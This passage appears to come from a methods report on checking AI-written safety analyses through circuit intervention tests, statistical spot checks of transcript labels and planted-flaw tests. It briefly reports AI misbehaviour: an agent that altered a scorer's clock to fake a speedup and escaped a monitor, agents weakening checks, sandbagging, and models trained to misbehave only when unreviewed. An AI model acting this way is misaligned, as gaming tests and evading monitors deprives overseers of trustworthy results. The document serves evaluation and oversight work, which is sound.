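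Real features with their own explanations scored higher than features from an untrained autoencoder and real features with random explanations. The scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that do badly in one test often do well in the other. A checker should therefore choose the test that fits the claim. Fuzzing suits the claim that a feature responds to French text, and intervention scoring suits the claim that it makes the model write French. A high intervention score shows only what a feature can do when someone changes it. Its normal activity may be too weak to have the same effect.

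A more demanding test would replace a feature's real activity with the activity predicted for it, then continue running the model. If people or AIs can predict the activity of a model's features, the model's performance should hardly suffer. Paulo and Belrose report trying this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

### Grading an AI analyst against published answers

All these tests require experiments on the target model. It would be easier to give an AI analyst a circuit that people have already explained and compare its explanation with theirs. Haklay and colleagues did this for six circuits from published analyses, each with between 8 and 64 attention heads. In two of them, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the others, models complete acronyms, pick a later year, recall an object's colour, or track which box holds which object.

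For each component, the agent could look at attention patterns, patch activity, and use the *logit lens*, which shows what next token a component's output would favour. It designed many of its own prompts, such as sentences for the Mary-and-John task in which both people act, or in which a company gives something to a client. Over three full runs it made 6,382 tool calls, with an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job.

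Another AI, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a *one-shot* system, which received the results of a fixed set of experiments and wrote its explanations in a single pass. The matching didn't take into account whether the agent had tested its ideas, and it can be lenient. For example, the circuit for picking a later year has only two published descriptions, so a judge that guessed at random would be right about half the time.

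Some of the published answers were doubtful. The researchers found that the "previous-token head" mostly attended to tokens other than the previous one, and that several heads in the box-tracking circuit did not consistently do what the original paper described.

Claude could also give at least one of the answers from memory. When the researchers asked about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it tools, Claude listed the heads by number and explained what they do. This was easy to miss because during the analysis Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorised the circuit too. For box tracking, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments.

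Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing the experimental results with scrambled versions of themselves. Accuracy barely changed while the scrambled share was small, but dropped substantially once it exceeded 70%. So memory cannot explain all of the agent's success. The test doesn't show how much memory contributed at lower noise levels, where Claude may have remembered the answer or still been able to see the pattern through the noise.

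### Swapping heads that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly affect the model. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it copies. They measured how much each swap changed the model's predictions on 40 examples and used the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

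They then scored the analyst's groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is positive if the head is closer on average to its own group than to the nearest other one. The table shows the average scores for five of the six tasks. Its last column gives the rank correlation between a grouping's score and its agreement with the published groups.

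| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

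The test clearly separates real groupings from random ones but is less useful for telling a good grouping from a mediocre one. Even the published groups score only 0.02 to 0.21. On Pythia-160M, the score is almost unrelated to agreement with the experts. The circuit for that model also contains the doubtful "previous-token head", so errors in the published groups may be part of the reason.

A more basic limitation is that the score depends on how the analyst groups the heads, not on how it describes them. An analyst that grouped the heads correctly but swapped the descriptions of two groups would get the same score. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs. A checker who does that needs another test for the chosen run, because its high score may be partly luck.

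### How intervention tests go wrong

An intervention can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so that its output reflects the damage. Redwood Research prefers to insert activity from real inputs for this reason, but one of its parenthesis tests combined activity from up to 51 inputs, and such a mixture may be unnatural even if each piece is real. The choice of method also affects the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that measured faithfulness is highly sensitive to such choices. It examined the Mary-and-John circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of connections but tested by removing whole heads. A checker can choose the method before testing, then repeat the test with a second method and treat the claim as insecure if only one of them supports it.

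Backup heads can hide the effect of removing other heads, as they did in GPT-2 Small. Patching is less vulnerable to this because the original heads stay in place and carry the wrong information. A circuit can also exaggerate an effect if it omits components that suppress the behaviour. GPT-2 Small has two heads that work against the correct name, and without them the circuit's logit difference rises to 4.07, above the whole model's 3.56. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit had a faithfulness score of 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match. A checker who only looks for a high score would pass that circuit, so scores above 1 should count as errors too.

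More than one proposed mechanism can pass the same test. In the sample report, the heads might respond to the user's wrong answer or to the user's confident tone. If every user in the test who states a wrong answer also sounds confident, causal scrubbing allows the same replacements under either explanation, so both get the same score. The checker needs conversations that separate the two, such as one with a hesitant user who states a wrong answer and one with a confident user who states no answer.

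Wang and colleagues made a prediction of this kind: if GPT-2 Small finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated and choosing the other, then mentioning Mary again should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. But the result could have contradicted their explanation, and it would not be expected if repetition played no role.

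As with labelling prompts, an analyst can try many interventions and report only the ones that worked. Barez and colleagues describe such cherry-picking as a problem across the field, along with missing comparisons to simple baselines. To prevent it, the analyst should commit to the claim before the checker draws the test inputs and interventions. The checker should also intervene on random sets of heads of the same size, and test whether removing the claimed heads harms tasks that the mechanism should not affect. If removing them damages everything the model does, they are not a mechanism for giving in to users.

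Random draws prevent the analyst from choosing convenient tests, but they can miss flaws that a targeted search finds, as they did with Wang and colleagues' circuit. So the checker also needs a person or an AI to search for the most damaging intervention. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the explanation that change the result as much as possible. If an added detail sharply lowers the score, the original explanation left out something important.

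### The cost of finding a mechanism and of testing it

Searching for a mechanism takes many more runs than testing one. To find which of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads affect a given part of the model, Wang and colleagues patched each head in turn on more than 200 pairs of sentences. One round of this takes about 58,000 runs, counting two per head for each pair plus the initial runs. They needed several rounds because, after finding each group of heads, they searched for the heads that feed it. Testing a named set of heads by removing them on 200 sentences takes 200 runs.

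Newer methods have greatly reduced the computation needed for the search. Barez and colleagues describe one that estimates the importance of every connection from two forward runs and one backward run for each input. Working out what the components do takes more effort, and Haklay and colleagues note that it has usually taken several researchers a lot of time. A test avoids most of that work because the analyst has already stated an answer. But thorough tests can also require a lot of computation. In the worst case, the amount needed for causal scrubbing grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

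A mechanism can also reduce the computation needed to prove something about a model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied small models that read a list of numbers and output the largest. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, proving a model's accuracy by brute force requires running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. If someone explains that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it, a program can instead check that the larger number attracts more attention in each of about 2,000 pairs, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly.

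The shorter proof has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so it might guarantee only 90% accuracy for a model that is right 99% of the time. The closer the guarantee is to the real accuracy, the better the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a provable lower bound on accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the bound will be weak but still true, so the checker does not have to trust the analyst.

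So far, this works only for very small models. The 2024 study used models with one attention layer and no MLPs. Its main obstacle was that the small errors an explanation ignores add up quickly when the proof has to allow for the worst case of each. Nobody could currently write such a proof for the claim that a few attention heads cause a large model to give in to its users.

### The cost for the sample report

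Suppose the sample report names six heads. Six heads have only 64 subsets, so the checker can test completeness on all of them. The table assumes 200 new pairs of conversations, one with the user's wrong answer and one without, and a price of 0.2 cents per run.

| Step | Runs | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the exact claim, the method and the pass marks | – | 3 |
| Look over 200 pairs of conversations written by an AI | – | 3 |
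| Run all pairs unchanged | 400 | – |
| Patch the six heads in both directions | 400 | – |
| Remove each of the 64 subsets, from the model and from the circuit alone | 25,600 | – |
| Remove 100 random sets of six heads | 20,000 | – |
| Run three unrelated tasks with and without the heads | 1,200 | – |
| Interpret the results and try targeted interventions | – | 4 |
| Total | 47,600 | 10 |

The test costs about $95 for computing and $1,500 for the expert's time. If experts would need 80 of the 400 hours to find the mechanism themselves, at a cost of $12,000, the test costs about an eighth as much.

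If the six heads had no special role, they would have a larger effect than all 100 random sets only about 1% of the time. However, this comparison would not reveal that one of the six heads is wrong, because the random sets are easy to beat. To estimate recall on such errors, the checker could replace one head at a time with a neighbour from the same layer and count how often the altered claim fails. This adds a few thousand runs for each altered claim, or less than $60 if the checker repeats all 64 subsets, and takes almost no expert time.

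## Checking a random sample

One set of experiments can test the claim about six attention heads, but the sample report's transcript labels are 5,000 separate claims, and reading every transcript would take 417 hours. A checker can instead make a *spot check* by drawing some transcripts at random, reading them closely, and using the errors among them to estimate how many the rest contain.

The checker should draw the sample only after the analyst has handed in its final labels. An analyst that knew in advance which transcripts a person would read could label only those carefully. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) describes an election audit that follows the same order. The voting system first commits to its reading of every ballot. Auditors then confirm that these readings add up to the announced result, and compare a random sample of them with the ballots. For the sample report, the checker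 would store a copy of the label file, confirm that 40 of its 5,000 labels are "deceptive", and then pick transcripts with a random number generator that the analyst cannot influence.

If the analyst changes its labelling instructions after seeing the errors, the checker needs a new sample. When Dubois and colleagues compared their AI's refusal labels with human ones, they noticed that some agents gave up by declaring the task unsolvable. They widened the definition of refusal and compared the new labels with the same validation set. Revising the definition is a good way to improve a labeller, but the second comparison may overstate its accuracy because they had fitted the definition to those transcripts.

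### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of the labels is wrong. A randomly drawn label is right with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the error rate at which a clean sample becomes unlikely, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if n random items contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, a checker would draw an error-free sample at most about 5% of the time.

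For the sample report, finding no errors in 300 transcripts gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. Reading them takes 25 expert hours and costs $3,750. If the checker does find errors, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three, so three errors in 300 transcripts give an upper bound of 2.6%.

A sample of 300 gives almost the same bound for 5,000 transcripts as for 5 million, so a fixed percentage is a poor way to choose a sample size. Dubois and colleagues found the right size hard to determine and settled on 25% of their dataset. Sampling 25% would mean reading 25 transcripts from a collection of 100, which gives a bound of 12%, or 1,250 from a collection of 5,000, which gives a bound of 0.24%.

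While building its MALT dataset, METR (2025) had an AI edit models' written reasoning to remove any mention that someone had told them to misbehave. Staff reviewed a hundred runs and found no incorrect edits. If they chose the runs at random, up to 3% of the edits could still be wrong, which is about 130 of the 4,426 runs with written reasoning.

A 1% bound on the error rate is weak for something as rare as deception. It allows up to 50 errors in 5,000 labels, more than the 40 transcripts the analyst flagged. If all 50 errors were missed deception, the true rate of deception would be 1.8% instead of 0.8%.

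### Rare errors and grouped errors

Sampling is least reliable when the errors are serious but few. Suppose the analyst labelled 5 of the 5,000 transcripts harmless although they show the model sabotaging its user's work. A random sample of n transcripts misses all five with a probability of about (1 − n/5,000)⁵, which is 73% for a sample of 300. To reduce that to 5%, the checker has to read about 2,250 transcripts, which takes 188 hours and costs about $28,000. If there were only one mislabelled transcript, the checker would have to read 4,750 for the same probability.

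The rule of three also assumes that the checker draws each item independently. A checker might prefer to draw 30 tasks and read ten transcripts from each, because attempts at the same task share the same background and are faster to read. But errors may cluster within tasks. If one task is a bluffing game and the analyst mistakes bluffs for deception, most of the labels for that task will be wrong.

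Let σ² be the variance of a single label's error, m the number of transcripts per group, and ρ the correlation between errors in the same group. The variance of a group's average is then

σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If errors were independent, the variance of the mean of a group of m transcripts would be σ²/m. A correlation of ρ between errors in the same group multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and dividing the sample size by this factor gives the *effective sample size*. For 30 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 300 transcripts are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. If all 300 are clean, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5.5% instead of 1%.

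The checker can avoid this loss by drawing 300 transcripts one at a time from the full list. The 1% bound then holds for those 5,000 transcripts even if the errors come in groups. It may not hold for other users or tasks. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for example, a single user accounts for almost half of the severe cases of agents weakening checks, so the rate of such cases depends heavily on that user. A shared cause, such as a mistaken definition of deception, can also produce errors across the whole collection, and a larger sample does not help with those errors.

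### Separate samples and heavier sampling

A plain random sample of 300 would contain only two or three of the 40 flagged transcripts. It is better to sample the flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*. The checker can read all 40 flagged transcripts and 260 of the other 4,960 in the same 25 hours.

Only the unflagged sample can reveal missed cases, and there may be many of them. In METR's dataset, the 8,229 transcripts presumed harmless without a full review may contain more bad behaviour than people had confirmed. METR estimated that 6% of those labels, or about 490, are wrong. It had confirmed fewer than 200 cases of models misbehaving without being prompted to.

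If the 260 sampled unflagged transcripts are all clean, up to 1.15% of all 4,960 unflagged transcripts, or about 57, could still be deceptive. Even if all 40 flags are right, the analyst's recall could then be as low as 40 out of 97, or 41%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the checker would have to rule out ten missed cases, which means reading about 1,280 unflagged transcripts and finding no deception. That would take 107 hours. A spot check therefore needs far fewer transcripts to show that most labels are right than to show that the analyst catches most deception.

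The checker can improve these odds by reading more transcripts where errors are likely or serious. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling every label category and the uncertain cases, with extra samples of rare but critical ones. Suppose the analyst also scored each transcript for suspicion, and 500 unflagged transcripts scored just below the threshold for a flag. The checker could read 125 of these, or one in four, and 135 of the remaining 4,460, or one in 33. Each error then counts for the number of transcripts it represents, so three errors in the first group and one in the second give an estimate of 3 × 4 + 1 × 33 = 45 missed cases.

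How well this plan works depends on how accurate the suspicion scores are. If all five sabotage transcripts were among the 500 suspicious ones, the plan would have a 76% chance of finding at least one, compared with 24% for a plain sample of 260. If all five were among the rest, the chance would fall to 14%.

Some real scores would suit heavier sampling near the borderline. For CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several AI reviewers rated each transcript, and CAISI counted a detection when their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. Transcripts that averaged 4 would be obvious ones to check. But METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the extremes. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program changed the scorer's clock so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. The monitor gave that run a 0 for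 cheating, so heavier sampling of borderline scores would have missed it.

### Stopping rules from election audits

A checker does not have to fix the sample size in advance. In a *risk-limiting audit*, election officials compare ballots with the announced result until the evidence that the result is right is strong enough, and count every ballot if it never is. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) defines such an audit as one with a large, predetermined chance of leading to a full recount whenever a recount would change the outcome. Audits of a fixed percentage of ballots generally do not guarantee this.

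*RiLACS* (2021) treats these audits as *sequential tests*, which allow the auditor to look at the evidence after every draw. A simple version for the transcripts compares how well two error rates, 0.5% and 2%, explain the results so far:

1. The checker starts with a score of 1.
2. Each correct label multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015.
3. Each wrong label multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25.
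4. The checker accepts the labels once the score reaches 20.

If the true error rate is 2% or more, the score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of reaching 20, however long the checker continues. If the checker finds no errors, the score reaches 20 after 198 transcripts, or 16.5 hours, and the checker can stop. Each error adds about 92 transcripts.

A fixed sample of 150 transcripts with no label errors would support the same 2% bound with less reading. But a checker who finds an error, discards the sample and draws another 150 gives the labels a second chance to pass. If the checker draws up to five samples this way, labels with a 2% error rate would pass 22% of the time.

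Deciding whether to stop after every transcript is awkward when several people read in parallel. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) covers audits in rounds, after each of which officials accept the result, order a full count or draw more ballots. *PROVIDENCE* (2022) criticises a rule that accepts a result if the evidence was sufficient at any point as the ballots were drawn, even if later ballots in the same round weakened it. Under that rule, one audit passed with a measured risk of 5.4%, although its complete sample gave 36.6%. A team that reads transcripts in batches should therefore use a rule designed for batches and judge the whole batch.

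### How often people agree with AI labels

Several groups compared AI labels with human ones in 2025 and 2026. For *DailySafe* (2026), a test of AI assistants in everyday conversations with images, researchers checked Claude Opus 5.5's labels on 300 random conversations. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people judged whether each of 90 answers broke a given rule. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people labelled each of 160 agent runs safe or unsafe. For *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person sorted 105 answers into categories such as compliance and refusal. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government bodies from several countries gave two agents 156 tasks about fraud and data leaks in each of nine languages.

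| Comparison | Items | AI and human agree | Two humans agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, refusals | 400 | 99.0% | – |
| *DailySafe*, safety | 300 | 89.7% | – |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 160 | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* | 105 | 68.6% | – |
| Seah and colleagues, by language | 156 per agent | 59–85% | – |

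Except on refusals, the AI labels disagreed with people's labels on at least a tenth of the items, well above the 1% upper bound that a sample of 300 with no disagreements would give. Where two people labelled the same items, they disagreed with each other almost as often as with the AI, so much of the disagreement probably comes from unclear questions.

An overall agreement rate can also hide a category in which the AI is nearly always wrong. In the study of system prompts, the AI matched the human on 67 of the 74 answers that the human had labelled compliance, refusal or a request for clarification. It matched only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help", and none of the four in another category. In a collection with few answers from those last two categories, overall agreement would be much higher, although the AI would be no better at recognising them.

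Rare behaviour makes this problem worse. If 40 of 5,000 transcripts are deceptive, a program that labels every transcript "honest" matches a perfect reader's labels 99.2% of the time. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared a small AI judge with a baseline that always gave the same answer on 54 items. For most types of label, the judge did about as well as the baseline, even though the judge's prompt included the expected behaviour.

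*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The program that labels everything honest has a kappa of 0. In *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa was 0.71 between the AI and people, and 0.76 among people. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports that its tool's evaluations correlate strongly with hand-labelled judgements. A correlation is less informative about errors than kappa, because scores that are all two points too low can still correlate perfectly with the hand-labelled ones.

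Seah and colleagues found that AI judges were usually more lenient than people, though not in Mandarin Chinese. When agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI judges passed it. Another task was to move money out of stolen accounts, which the AI judges took for a harmless request. Errors like these make a model look safer than it is, and they don't average out over more transcripts.

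The way AI and human labels are compared can inflate agreement. Seah and colleagues kept the AI labels off the annotators' main sheet so that the labels would not influence them. *DailySafe* inspected each disagreement between the AI and the human. Unless it also rechecked the cases where both agreed, this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* used a less formal check, spot-checking positive and negative AI labels, but said that a statistical validation would have been better.

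### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

AI labels are cheap compared with an expert's time. AISI paid about £30 to have an AI scan 90 long transcripts for one feature, or 33 pence each, while five minutes of an expert's time costs $12.50. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the resulting choice between a few human labels, which give an estimate that varies a lot by chance, and many AI labels, which give a biased one.

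*Prediction-powered inference* uses both. It takes the rate according to the AI and corrects it by the average difference between human and AI labels in a random sample:

estimate = AI rate on all items + average of (human label − AI label) in the sample

Suppose the checker reads a plain random sample of 300 transcripts. The analyst flagged two of them, and the checker agrees with both flags but finds two more deceptive transcripts. The correction is 2/300, or 0.67%, so the estimate is 0.8% + 0.67% = 1.47%. The human labels alone would give 4/300, or 1.33%.

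The combined estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone. Its standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies between samples, is about 0.47 percentage points, compared with 0.66 for the human labels alone. Without the AI, the checker would need almost 600 human labels to get the same precision. These standard errors are rough because there are only two disagreements, but the method works in general because the differences between good AI labels and human labels vary less than the human labels themselves.

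If the AI labels are poor, the differences can vary more, and adding the AI labels then makes the estimate worse. A refinement called PPI++ gives the AI labels a weight that can fall to zero. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes the sampling plan does not depend on the labels seen so far, although newer versions relax this. A checker who uses early findings to choose what to read next needs one of those newer versions.

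According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for frontier models, labels from an AI judge can at best double the value of the human labels. By that result, 300 human labels plus any number of AI labels would be worth at most 600 human labels. The gain in the example above is close to that limit.

### When the human reader is wrong

All these methods treat the human label as correct. If the reader has recall r and false-positive rate f at spotting wrong labels, and the true error rate is p, the reader will report a rate of

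q = rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

For example, suppose a reader has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If they report that 8% of labels are wrong, the true rate is probably (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 4%, and about 60% of the reported errors are false alarms. If the reader finds no errors in a sample of n transcripts, the rule of three becomes 3/(rn), where r is the recall. With 300 transcripts, the upper bound on the error rate is then 1.25% at a recall of 0.8 and 2% at a recall of 0.5.

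When two readers label the same transcripts, their agreement rate can be used to estimate roughly how often each is wrong. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, pairs of readers agreed on 128 of 160 runs, or 80%. If both are right with the same probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.8 gives a ≈ 0.89, so each reader would be wrong about 11% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher.

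A reader like that would make about 34 mistakes in 300 transcripts, but if 1% of the analyst's labels were wrong, there would be only three real errors. The 1% bound is therefore realistic for clear questions such as refusal, but probably not for deception.

Labels are much more reliable when two readers agree on them. Under the same assumptions, only 1.6% of agreed labels are wrong, or about 2 of the 128. The AI judge gave a different label in 19 of the 128 cases, so most of these differences are probably the AI's mistakes.

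### The cost for the sample report

A reasonable plan is for the second reader to read the flagged transcripts and a small share of the others. The table is for a hypothetical case in which the readers disagree on ten transcripts.

| Step | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| Define what counts as an error and draw the sample | 1.0 |
| Two people read all 40 flagged transcripts | 6.7 |
| One person reads 260 unflagged transcripts | 21.7 |
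| A second person reads 60 of those 260 | 5.0 |
| Settle ten disagreements at 30 minutes each | 5.0 |
| Total | 39.3 |

Checking the sample costs about $5,900, almost three times what the analyst spent on the whole report and about a tenth of the cost of redoing it. Sampling works less well for items that take longer to judge. At 30 minutes each, an expert needs 30 hours to check 60 of the 1,000 feature explanations, and even if all 60 are right, the upper bound on the error rate is still 5%.

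### What no sample reveals

Checking a sample can expose errors only in work the analyst did. In AISI's study of cybersecurity tests, one model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. A reader who checked those transcripts would have confirmed that the model failed the tasks, but AISI could not tell whether the model was able to solve them.

Some transcripts give the model no opportunity to misbehave. Many of the coding sessions that Transluce studied had no review step, so the agents in them could not have evaded one. Counting such transcripts can make a reported rate misleading even if every label is correct. If only 500 of the sample report's 5,000 transcripts gave the model anything to gain from deception, 40 cases would mean that it deceived in 8% of those 500, ten times the reported rate of 0.8%.

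Other behaviour cannot be detected from a single transcript. METR warns that a model that deliberately underperforms may look just like a weaker model, and that detecting this may require comparing its results across many tasks. Two careful readers could wrongly agree that each transcript shows a genuine failure.

The largest gap in checking a random sample is that it misses behaviour that only a new experiment would reveal. In a 2026 study, Anthropic invented situations in which an agent's failure could do damage, simulated them with the auditing tool Petri, and read the transcripts for harmful behaviour. A sample of earlier transcripts could not have shown how the models behave in those situations, because nobody had invented the situations yet. For the same reason, the 5,000 transcripts cannot support the sample report's claim that the model has no hidden behaviour. A checker can test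 that claim better by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and seeing whether the analyst finds it.

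## How to build and read a planted-flaw test

When an analyst reports finding no hidden behaviour, either there was none or the analyst missed it. Planting known flaws shows how likely the analyst is to miss something.

### Testing the analyst and testing the checker

Planted flaws can test either the analyst or the checker. To measure the analyst's recall, the developer can train a bad behaviour into a *target model* and give that model to the analyst. To measure the checker's recall, someone can put an error into a finished *safety analysis* and give it to the checker. A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. An analyst might find 18 of 20 planted behaviours even if the person who checks its reports would approve every report.

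"Nothing was found" counts as evidence only if the analyst and the checker both do well on their tests. The analyst's test measures how often its search succeeds when it runs as intended. That recall doesn't apply if, on the model the developer wants to release, the search crashed after 50 of 2,000 prompts or the summary left out a transcript that shows the behaviour. The checker's test measures whether it catches such errors, which the developer can plant by cutting a search log short or deleting a transcript from a summary. If the checker approves the altered reports too, its approval of the real one is no evidence that the report is sound.

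### Building the test

The planted flaws should resemble the ones people fear. A model that is rude in every conversation is a poor stand-in for one that misbehaves only when nobody is watching. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models of the second kind in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. One warns users about obvious dangers except when its instructions mention that nobody reviews its answers.

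Errors suitable for testing a checker are those that analysts really make, such as code that implements the wrong method or an explanation that is slightly too broad. Some kinds are much easier to catch than others, so recall needs to be reported separately for each kind. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) planted errors in AI-written records of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. An AI judge caught 98.8% of the verdicts that contradicted the record's own findings, but fluent prose led it to miss gaps in the reasoning.

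Next, somebody has to confirm that each flaw has its intended effect. Kane and colleagues considered 13 models from *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted behaviours. They registered two conditions in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the original model had to lie above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The failures included a model trained to flatter users and one trained to favour Russian interests. An analyst that found only the seven working behaviours would have scored 54% on the full set, losing marks for behaviours that did not appear reliably.

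It also helps to test the model without the trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained medical models with demographic biases, such as choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and tested them on cases with and without the relevant patient detail. If a model chose aggressive treatment for everyone, "biased by age" would be the wrong entry in the answer key.

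Errors in written work need confirming too. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 AI models review chip designs written as code, and used a simulator to establish which designs were buggy. Six of the 120 "buggy" designs actually worked correctly and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers appeared to miss.

The flawed items then have to be mixed with clean ones, ideally a clean version of each flawed item. Mahmud used a correct and a buggy version of every design. Kane and colleagues trained a well-behaved control for each of their five models, then tried ten known tricks for drawing out bad behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it. Every trick drew out the behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the flawed models and the controls. Without the controls, an auditor could have mistaken those answers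 for evidence of a planted flaw.

Some clean items should be designed to provoke false alarms. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor reviewed the work of chains of AI agents. In 7,996 clean cases where no agent had reported a problem, the auditor reported none either, so a test with only those cases would have measured a false-positive rate of zero. But where an agent had wrongly raised an alarm, the auditor claimed a defect in 35% of cases with one set of agents and 75% with another. With the second set, it claimed defects in only 40% of the cases that had one.

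The tested party must not know which items are flawed, or how many. In an earlier run of the same study, the researchers told the auditor that someone had introduced a defect, even when the case was clean. They disclosed this and changed the instructions to allow for cases with no defect.

Before the test, the developer should also decide what counts as naming the flaw, how many guesses the tested party gets, and how to score a vague answer. The developer should report false alarms as well as the flaws found. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed slightly fewer of the bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5 (1.8% against 3.5%), but it rejected far more of the correct designs (58.8% against 1.8%).

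Even a two-item test is worth running because it can expose an auditor that flags everything or nothing, although it cannot measure the auditor's recall. *Veritas* (2026), for example, tested its AI auditor on one grading program written to be correct and one with a planted defect.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also show roughly how many natural errors a checker has missed. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a copy of the sample report. The checker finds 14 of them, plus 7 errors that nobody planted. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 7 are about 70% of all the natural errors:

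total = natural errors found × planted errors / planted errors found = 7 × 20 / 14 = 10

About 3 natural errors therefore remain.

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this method, called *error seeding*, to estimate the number of bugs in a program. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, explains that the method comes from counting wildlife. Biologists catch some fish, tag them and release them. The share of tagged fish in a second catch indicates what share of the population they tagged.

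The central assumption is that a search misses the same proportion of planted and natural errors. Knight and Ammann (1985) tested such assumptions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. They took 17 programs that did the same job and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. According to a later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, both planted and natural errors could be very hard to find, which supports the method. But errors of the same type varied in how hard they were to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

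The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. It also depends on chance, since finding 14 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true recall from about 46% to 88%.

| Recall on natural errors | Natural errors in total | Still in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, as measured | 10 | 3 |
| 88%, the top of the range | 8 | 1 |
| 46%, the bottom of the range | 15 | 8 |
| 35%, if natural errors are half as easy to find | 20 | 13 |

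The true uncertainty is somewhat wider, because finding 7 natural errors also depended partly on luck. Planting more errors would narrow the range. If the checker found 140 of 200 planted errors, the estimated total would be between 9 and 11. But if the planted errors were too easy to find, the true total could still be 20, because planting more of them doesn't correct the overestimate of the share of natural errors the checker catches.

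Mills also worked out what a perfect score is worth. A guide from the US National Bureau of Standards gives the formula. If a checker finds all S planted errors and at most E natural ones, the confidence that there are no more than E natural errors is

S / (S + E + 1)

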